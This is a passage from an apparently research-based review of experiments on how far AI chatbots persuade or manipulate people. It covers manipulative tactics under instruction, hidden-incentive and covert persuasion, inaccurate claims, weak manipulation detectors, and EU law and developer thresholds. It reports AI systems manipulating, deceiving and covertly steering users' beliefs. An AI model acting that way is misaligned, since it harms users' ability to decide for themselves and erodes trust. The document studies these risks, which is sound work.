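| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Actions changed less than ratings. About 40% of participants signed a petition in line with the goal after talking with the AI told to manipulate, compared with 34% after reading the cards. In the finance experiments, 62% staked their bonus after talking with that AI, compared with 52% after reading the cards. The AI had no significant effect on donations in the policy experiments or on either action in the health experiments. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views but more likely to act.

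In the health experiment, the AI that was not told to manipulate surprisingly strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Participants found the AI repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were also more persuasive in the health experiment than in the others.

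### Propensity without efficacy

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model check every reply in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning people against another group, making them doubt their sources, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, false urgency, and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

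The 8.8% rate is per reply, and each conversation contained at least five exchanges, so the share of conversations containing a tactic could be higher. If every reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. With a 30.3% chance, 84% would. Tactics probably cluster in some conversations, so the real shares are likely to be lower than these estimates.

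The instructions more than tripled the use of manipulative tactics on public policy but had little effect on participants' beliefs. The share of participants who flipped was 49% with the instructions and 46% without them, and the share who strengthened their views was 56% with them and 55% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy and that evaluators should measure both.

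That seems right, but the estimated difference in flips is about 3 points with a margin of error of about 6, so manipulation could still have added several points. And in three other comparisons, the AI told to manipulate was significantly more effective than the one that was not. It strengthened more views in finance (49% against 42%) and in health (59% against 50%), and it flipped more views in health (55% against 41%). The researchers did not count the tactics in those conversations because they had checked the automated judge's accuracy only on policy conversations. The health results may not be due to manipulation. Participants there also rated the AI told to manipulate as more knowledgeable and helpful, so the other AI may simply have been bad at conversation.

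People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it turned them against another group or made them doubt their sources. However, the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random. The AI may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure without causing it. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so these results are weak grounds for ranking tactics.

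### Detecting manipulation in ordinary advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found a similar gap in conversations about everyday problems. The project, called PUPPET, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who asked GPT-4o for advice on matters such as loneliness, investing or whether to trust companies with their data. In some conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful, such as making users depend on it emotionally, or beneficial, such as encouraging their independence. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 exchanges.

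Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score all the conversations with prompts from four existing systems for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. Correlations for the yes-or-no detectors ranged from −0.023 to 0.039, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The only significant correlation was a weak one, 0.137, for a rating of overall persuasiveness.

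This result shows that evaluators can't use these detectors to estimate how far a conversation moved someone, but it is not strong evidence that manipulation makes no difference. Shen and colleagues measured the size of each person's change regardless of its direction, so someone who moved away from the AI's advice counted the same as someone who moved equally far toward it. Much of the movement may also have been noise, since people seldom give the same rating twice on a 100-point scale.

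Language models did better when asked to predict a participant's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. Correlations between predicted and actual change were mostly 0.38 to 0.46. Some of that success may come from the initial rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to move down than up. The models also differed in how much change they predicted. The actual average was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

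The gap between tactics and effects may exist because a persuader's goal matters more than its tactics. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in which AI systems with a hidden harmful objective led people towards worse financial and emotional choices. Adding explicit psychological strategies made the systems only slightly more effective. A persuader that chooses its arguments to serve a hidden goal may not need to appeal to guilt or fear.

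### True statements chosen to mislead

Such a persuader is a problem for the definition. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics, and selecting facts was not one of them. The AI that was not told to manipulate could leave out every fact that hurt its case and still score zero, so the 91.2% of its replies with none of these tactics were not necessarily rational persuasion.

El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that change the environment in which people choose, a group they rate as an intermediate risk, below deception. Gabriel and colleagues say that an assistant's openness about its own aims supports rational persuasion only to the extent that it is full and unselective. If the same standard applied to arguments, nearly everybody who argues a case would be a manipulator, including barristers and campaigners. So would whoever wrote the information cards used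 by Akbulut and colleagues, and their study would have compared one form of manipulation with another.

A more plausible rule is that selection is manipulative when the omitted facts would change the person's mind and the persuader has reason to know it. Under this rule, the doctor who mentions only the one trial in which his drug worked is manipulative, but an advocate who leaves out a weak objection is not. To apply the rule, an evaluator has to find out what people would believe with the missing facts, which is a question about the informed baseline. The third definition therefore depends on the first in these cases, but only for judging what the persuader left out.

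### Feelings that carry reasons

Emotional appeals are also hard to sort by type. A doctor who describes what lung cancer is like may frighten a smoker, but the fear is appropriate to the danger and may help the smoker take it seriously. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that relevant emotions belong in rational thought. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of an appeal to fear also excludes the doctor's description, since it covers only dangers that the speaker exaggerates or makes up.

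Their definition of an appeal to guilt has no such exception. It covers making someone feel they have done wrong or caused harm, whether or not they have. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a factory owner that his waste is making a village ill. By this definition the chatbot has used a manipulative tactic, even though the harm to the village is about the best reason he could have for changing his mind.

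The same difficulty affects the tactic of making people doubt their sources. A chatbot may do this by smearing a reliable newspaper, or by correctly pointing out that the newspaper has retracted its story. The definition covers raising questions, fair or not, about the validity of what other people or institutions have told the user. Some of what the judge flagged could therefore have been good argument, which may be part of the reason people were more likely to change their minds in conversations with that tactic.

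A rater often can't tell from a message's wording alone whether it is manipulative. To separate the good appeals from the bad, the rater would have to know whether the waste was making people ill and whether the newspaper had retracted its story.

### Labels that depend on the rater

Akbulut and colleagues tested their automated judge on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. They also built a harder test, mostly from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On that test, the judge agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time.

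The humans did not agree with one another either. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. On a small sample of the hard cases, alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the automated judge, and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary people. Agreement would be higher on a normal mix of replies, since this sample contained no obvious negatives, but evaluators most need a ruling on borderline replies.

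Mislabelling can also hide a real link between manipulation and belief change. Suppose that half of all conversations are manipulative, and that 60% of people change their minds after those conversations and 40% after the others. If a judge mislabels 30% of each kind, the measured rates will be 54% and 46%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 8. This could explain some of the near-zero correlations in the PUPPET study. Google DeepMind's comparison between the two sets of instructions avoids this problem, because each participant's AI was randomly assigned one set and no judge had to label anything.

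### The test in European law

The European Union's AI Act includes a version of the third definition. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if the technique thereby causes people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft that has the same structure as the final law.

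The article combines a process test (whether the system impaired people's ability to decide) with a counterfactual test (whether they would have decided differently). A system can meet one test without meeting the other. If a chatbot lies about a drug to a man who was already going to buy it, the lie may impair his judgement without changing his decision. An honest chatbot that persuades someone to buy a drug he wasn't going to buy changes his decision but leaves his judgement intact.

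The word "thereby" makes the article harder to apply, because the impairment has to be what changed the decision. This is hard to establish from the Google DeepMind experiments. More people signed a petition after talking with the AI than after reading the cards, but that could be due to good arguments or the appeal of a conversation. The closest test of manipulation itself compares the two sets of instructions, under which 40% and 39% signed. The evidence is weaker still for any one person, because average effects are usually consistent with a wide range of probabilities that the conversation changed that person's decision.

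The article is also much narrower than a definition of control over belief. It concerns decisions, so it would not cover a chatbot that misled millions of people about history without changing what they did. It also excludes harmless deceptions, such as the invented laboratory report that kept a woman from drinking contaminated water. Akbulut and colleagues could not have tested for significant harm, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical.

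The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to read the article but are not binding, according to Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The guidelines exempt what they call lawful persuasion, which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the prohibition applies only when a system distorts behaviour beyond lawful persuasion.

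Requiring transparency makes the persuader's aims part of the test, along with its arguments. If a chatbot gives only sound reasons but conceals that someone has paid for it to recommend a product, its persuasion would be hard to defend as lawful. The concealment alone would not make the chatbot a prohibited system, because the other conditions for prohibition would still have to be met.

### Developers' thresholds

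Some AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and are supposed to add protections when a model reaches one. In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*).

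In a March 2026 post about its experiments, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 of the framework followed on 17 April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks that the framework still covers.

Version 3.0 mixes two of the definitions of control: how a model changes minds ("manipulative") and how much power it has to change them ("systematically and substantially"). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) also combines them, describing what Google labels "harmful manipulation" as the risk that models could become so effective at persuasion that they can change users' beliefs. Google's own experiments do not separate the two either. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because it counts everyone who changed in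 the intended direction, whether through manipulation or good reasons.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a category of risk in 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes version 2 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its comparison of such documents. Under version 2, the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything would not put a model over a threshold. If the model used only honest arguments, it might not cross Google DeepMind's threshold either, because its capabilities would be powerful but arguably not manipulative.

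## How far do AI conversations move beliefs?

The largest experiments so far have found models that shift average opinion by between 2 and 16 points on a 100-point scale, usually in less than 15 minutes, and that persuade better than champion debaters. None has found a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything. The measured shifts are clearly influence, but whether any of them count as control depends on the definition, and each experiment tests some definitions better than others.

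### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political stances. They rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

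The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points on the agreement scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by about 9. These figures do not measure the share of people who changed sides. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved.

Talking with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it wrote. This advantage of conversation may not hold everywhere. In American studies, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

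### Why some models persuade better

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's main training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so post-training (how developers adapt a model after its main training) seems to matter more than size.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. For open models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

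Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some psychological approaches did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's values. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

The small gain from personal information is evidence against the idea that AI will gain control, under the second definition of power to produce a chosen belief, by finding the one argument that works on each person. If people differed greatly in which arguments moved them, a persuader who knew them well should have had a large advantage. However, every model in the experiment could already adjust to what people wrote.

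When Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies, the number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of persuasion. Each extra claim per conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. They connect this finding with Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, in which people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind. If a chatbot supplies enough new reasons for a policy, someone may come to support it even if none of their objections are answered.

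### More claims, fewer of them true

An automated fact-check rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

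The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones and start making false claims.

This result is hard to classify under the third definition, control as the bypassing of judgement. The models were most persuasive when they used facts and evidence, as rational persuasion does. But people can't reason well from a model's false claims, and they had no time to check them.

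The accuracy figures are even less informative under the first definition, Zaller's, which compares people's beliefs with an informed baseline. David Rand, a senior author of the experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". To apply Zaller's definition, the researchers would have needed to find out what similar people think after also hearing reliable information about the other side. Argyle similarly argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic debate works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

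The experiments also did not measure the steering range. Each effect is the difference between pushing people towards a stance and not pushing them, and the researchers did not report what happened when a model pushed people away from the same stance.

### Voting intentions in three countries

Experiments on three national elections come closer to measuring it, because the AI argued for either of two rival candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that promoted one of them. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

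Conversations with an AI promoting a candidate raised support for that candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. People who initially opposed the candidate moved most. Bailey and Torres (2025) report that the AI arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020.

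In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee pointed out that going from 100 to 98 on such a scale concedes very little, and asked whether anyone had switched sides. The supplement to the published paper partly answers this, because Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how many more people chose each candidate after the AI promoted that candidate than after it promoted the rival. The Canadian and Polish figures are from conversations in which the AI followed its standard instructions.

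| Election | Candidate | Difference in share of votes (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | ±1.3 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | ±1.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | ±3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | ±3.1 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | ±4.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | ±4.0 |

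These differences are steering ranges, so the experiments are directly relevant to the second definition. The bounds for any two conditions imply that at least about 3% of the Americans would have chosen Harris after one conversation but not after the other. The share could be much higher if some people moved away from the position the AI argued for. Nothing in these results suggests that the AI could reliably determine how a particular person votes.

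The AI had much less effect on American votes than on Canadian or Polish ones, perhaps because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before. Vargiu and Nai report that effects reached double digits on the 100-point scale for a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

Facts also mattered in these experiments. In Canada, intended votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points during conversations with the standard AI that promoted him, but by only 2.5 points when the AI had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries, models that promoted the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than models that promoted the opposing candidate.

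Lin and colleagues' results imply that at least one of the opposing AIs led opinion away from the informed baseline in Zaller's definition, even though the study did not measure that baseline. In a hypothetical example, 40% of people support a candidate, an AI arguing for her raises this to 45%, and an AI arguing for her rival lowers it to 37%. If 50% would support her when well informed, the rival's AI has led opinion away from the baseline. If 30% would, her own AI has. If exactly 40% would, both have.

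When two persuaders move opinion in opposite directions, at least one of them must be moving it away from the informed baseline, wherever that is. In the example, the results are 8 points apart, so at least one AI must leave opinion 4 or more points from the baseline. An AI that successfully argues both sides of a question therefore can't be leading people to informed opinion both times. The argument doesn't show which AI is misleading people, and it applies equally to two rival newspapers.

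### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments did not test AI against human persuaders, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to win. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

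In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy stances. Their effects are again in points on a 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

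The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

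The AI's lead depended on its speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. The AI's edge therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say, and there is little sign that it understands people better than a good debater does.

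Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with good judgement, provided the claims are true, but the third is a mental shortcut that a fast enough writer can exploit. The data do not show which explanation is right, or therefore how much of the AI's lead would count as control under the third definition.

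Participants' judgement did not protect them from false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### Relative skill

The elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, which is far from controlling anyone's beliefs, so beating them doesn't show that the AI has such control. A persuader with complete control also wouldn't necessarily beat its opponent, since an AI and a debater who could each convince everybody of anything would tie.

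To test for control under the second definition, we need to know how reliably the AI succeeds and for which target beliefs. Among people who opposed a stance beforehand, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. This is impressive for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. But even if the AI caused all of those changes, it failed to persuade about half of the people who had opposed the stance, so it would fall far short of a 90% reliability standard.

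The target stances were also favourable, because the debaters had picked the ones they expected to argue most persuasively and the AI argued for the same ones. This was a fair way to give the humans their best chance, but it provides little evidence of how persuasive the AI would be when arguing for a stance that someone else chose, or for the opposite of one of these.

### Donations of up to a pound

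The fourth experiment tested whether AI can persuade people to donate money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

People who talked with the canvassers gave about 7p more on average than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21p more. The AI's effect was about three times as large, though the sums were small and participants had only just received the money. The result shows that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say.

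Donations are less informative about belief. Someone may give 50p because she has learned what the charity achieves, or because refusing would be embarrassing after ten minutes of talking about it. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers both for informing them about the difference a donation makes and for pressing them to commit. But they rated it higher on everything the researchers asked about, so these ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling that the AI was convincing.

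### How long the changes last

After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments, and about a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment. The longest follow-up is from the 2026 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people about the same issues again five to ten months later. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

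Zaller's model would predict this kind of fading, because considerations come to mind less easily over time. Some of the new reasons may stay in memory but not affect a person's answers until something reminds them. Other people's arguments could also have caused the fading, but the experiments did not track these.

An effect that mostly disappears within a year is a serious weakness for a persuader who wants lasting control, unless repeated conversations can sustain it, and the researchers do not know whether they can. But many persuaders need a belief to last only until someone acts on it. A chatbot that talks with voters on the eve of an election, for example, would need its effect to last only until they vote the next day.

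### Small effects and close contests

Someone could accept all these limits and still think that such effects amount to control of something important. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and note that even shifts of this size can matter in close races. Suppose candidate A would otherwise beat candidate B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. If a company's chatbot talks with 100,000 of A's and B's voters, and 3% of those 100,000 switch from A to B, then B wins by 501,000 to 499,000.

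The chatbot changed the votes of 3% of the people it talked with. The company could not have predicted who would switch, but the total would be very predictable. If each person independently had a 3% chance of switching, the number of switchers would almost certainly be within 200 of 3,000, and B needs only a little over 2,000.

Under the second definition, then, the company could control who wins without controlling any particular voter's belief. This seems the right way to accommodate the argument. A persuader may be able to reliably shift average opinion even if they can't reliably shift any one person's belief, so evaluators need to specify whether they are measuring control of individual beliefs or of public opinion.

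The experiments may also understate how persuasive AI can be. Hackenburg and colleagues think their post-training results are probably a lower bound, because their second model chose only among replies to the same instructions. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and the AI had instructions to be truthful. Most of the evidence comes from single, short conversations. The last of the 2026 experiments ended in May, so none of them cover models released since.

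However, there is little sign so far that AI is rapidly becoming more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments on policy, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, only slightly more than the 11.8 points for GPT-4o in 2025, even though it was told to supply information, the kind of instruction that had worked best in the older experiments. The comparison is rough because the newer experiments covered ten policy stances instead of hundreds, but it fits the view that there are psychological limits to how far anyone can move people in one sitting.

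The election example also generously assumes that 100,000 voters would agree to talk politics with a chatbot and that nobody would be making the case to them for candidate A.

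## Do the effects survive choice and rival messages?

In most persuasion experiments, people talk with the AI because researchers assigned them to, and they hear no opposing arguments. Outside an experiment, they can close the window, change the subject, or talk to a friend who disagrees. If a persuader's effects vanish under those conditions, it has little control, defined as the power to produce a chosen belief, because it depends on someone else to provide a captive audience. Under the other definitions, its influence can still be objectionable. For example, someone who believes a chatbot's lie for one afternoon has grounds for complaint, even if they could have left at any time.

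The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have the long, information-heavy conversations that worked best in its research.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

In Zaller's model, people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that research on chatbots had mostly measured acceptance, and they tried to measure reception as well.

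They ran two survey experiments to measure acceptance. In the first, with 5,198 people, some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher after five weeks. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI. The second experiment covered three issues and used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds as the videos, and the chatbot again did no better.

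To estimate the cost of reception, Chen and colleagues started with advertisements. At 2024 election prices, showing an advertisement to 1,000 people cost about $50, or 5 cents a view. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive outside it. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%, and Chen and colleagues used the lowest. If 1% of a 5-point effect survives, an advertisement persuades one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

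For the chatbot, they recruited people in three ways and assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect, so that 20 conversations would persuade one person:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers | $2.39 | $48 |

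The chatbot looks cheaper only because the calculation keeps 100% of its survey effect and 1% of the advertisement's. The advertisement would cost $1 per persuaded voter without any discount and about $7 with the experts' median discount. Some difference in treatment is fair, since someone who types a reply must be paying attention, while a viewer may not be. But for the chatbot to be cheaper, it would have to keep a share of its survey effect roughly 50 to 75 times as large as the advertisement's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also report that people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those on Prolific.

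Persuading many people with a chatbot is also difficult. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even if the chatbot had persuaded all 73, it would have changed the minds of fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement, which is far from reliable control over that audience.

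These figures also count anyone who changes their opinion on a single policy as a persuaded voter. Many people could come to support lower fees for immigrants without changing their vote, so the cost per changed vote would be higher for both methods.

Newer models have improved on acceptance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four models available in August 2025 raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models' average effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. If the gains lasted equally well, a 50% larger effect would cut the cost per persuaded voter by a third, but it would not make people more willing to start the conversation.

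### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A company that runs a popular chatbot would not need to buy anyone's attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. The company could wait for users to mention a subject and then slip its own view into the chatbot's reply.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 participants, who were randomly assigned to three groups:

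- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the participant's existing view without saying that it was trying to persuade.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

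An effect of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero. The margin of error would be about 0.09 either way if the groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for people's earlier opinions, and narrower if it did. Even at the top of the wider range, covert persuasion would have had only about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The experiment also gives a rough minimum for the steering range, although the chatbot only argued against people's existing views. A persuader who wants someone to keep their present view can usually leave the subject alone, so the minimum is the effect of arguing against that view, provided that arguing in favour would not have backfired. For the covert chatbot, this minimum was about 1 percentage point after eight weeks.

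Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That argument is convincing for a chatbot that can try to persuade users only when a particular topic comes up, but less so when someone asks a chatbot how to vote, since that person has chosen a conversation much like the one in the experiments.

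Both groups used a chatbot for eight weeks, so the 0.034 is only the effect of adding covert arguments to one group's chatbot. If ordinary chatbots also shift their users' opinions in some direction, that shift would have occurred in both groups and would not appear in the difference between them.

### Too few conversations, or too little effect?

The small result could mean that the policy rarely came up, or that the covert arguments did little when it did. The average effect on everyone in the group is the share of people who heard the arguments, multiplied by the average effect on those people. Several combinations would produce 0.034:

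| Share who heard the covert arguments | Average effect on them (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

In the top row, a covert argument works almost as well as an open conversation, but hardly anyone hears one. The arguments in the bottom row reach everyone but have little effect.

The difference matters for predicting what another chatbot could do. If the top row is right, a chatbot could have a much larger effect if it found excuses to mention the policy, or if it argued about something people ask about every day. If the bottom row is right, more opportunities would add little. To have a larger effect, the chatbot would have to argue more openly, and people could then notice and stop listening.

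Both explanations are plausible. Few people discuss economic policy while asking for help with a cover letter. But a covert persuader also has to keep seeming like an ordinary assistant. Someone who asks how to invoice a customer might tolerate one remark about business taxes, but not the dozens of claims that seem to give AI its advantage in a debate. The covert remarks were also spread over eight weeks, so the effects of the early ones may have faded, while the open conversation came at the end.

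Secrecy should help the persuader in one respect, because people are more guarded when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 people in the United Kingdom. The same chatbot argued for a political stance with everyone, but only some participants saw a disclosure, either that it was AI or that it was meant to persuade them. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the chatbot's effect. The covert chatbot in the field experiment had very little effect even though it did not disclose this intent.

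Researchers could settle much of this with conversation logs. They can compare people in the covert group who raised the policy at least once with people in the unmodified group who did the same. Random assignment still protects this comparison, because the chatbot has not argued about the policy before someone first raises it. The logs would also show how many people raised it, and how often.

### Letting participants choose

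A survey experiment can include choice too. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk with the AI, to do something else, or to choose between the two. They can then estimate the conversation's effect separately for people who would choose it and people who would avoid it.

Let *s* be the share of the last group who choose the AI. The people who avoid it do the same thing as everyone in the no-conversation group, so support in those two groups can differ only because of the choosers. This gives

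effect on choosers = (support with a free choice − support with no conversation) / *s*

effect on avoiders = (support with a required conversation − support with a free choice) / (1 − *s*).

In the invented experiment from earlier, support was 50% without a conversation and 60% after the AI argued for the proposal. Suppose now that 20% choose to talk with it when they can. The average effect of a required conversation is 10 points in every row below, but the effect on choosers depends on support in the free-choice group:

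| Support with a free choice | Effect on choosers | Effect on avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| 50.4% | 2 points | 12 points |
| 52% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 54% | 20 points | 7.5 points |

In the top row, people who like talking politics with a chatbot already have firm opinions, and nearly all the measured persuasion happens among people who would never have started the conversation. An experiment with only required conversations would greatly exaggerate what the AI could do in ordinary use. In the bottom row, people who choose to talk to the chatbot are unusually open to what it says, but support in the whole population still rises by only 4 points instead of 10, because most people choose not to.

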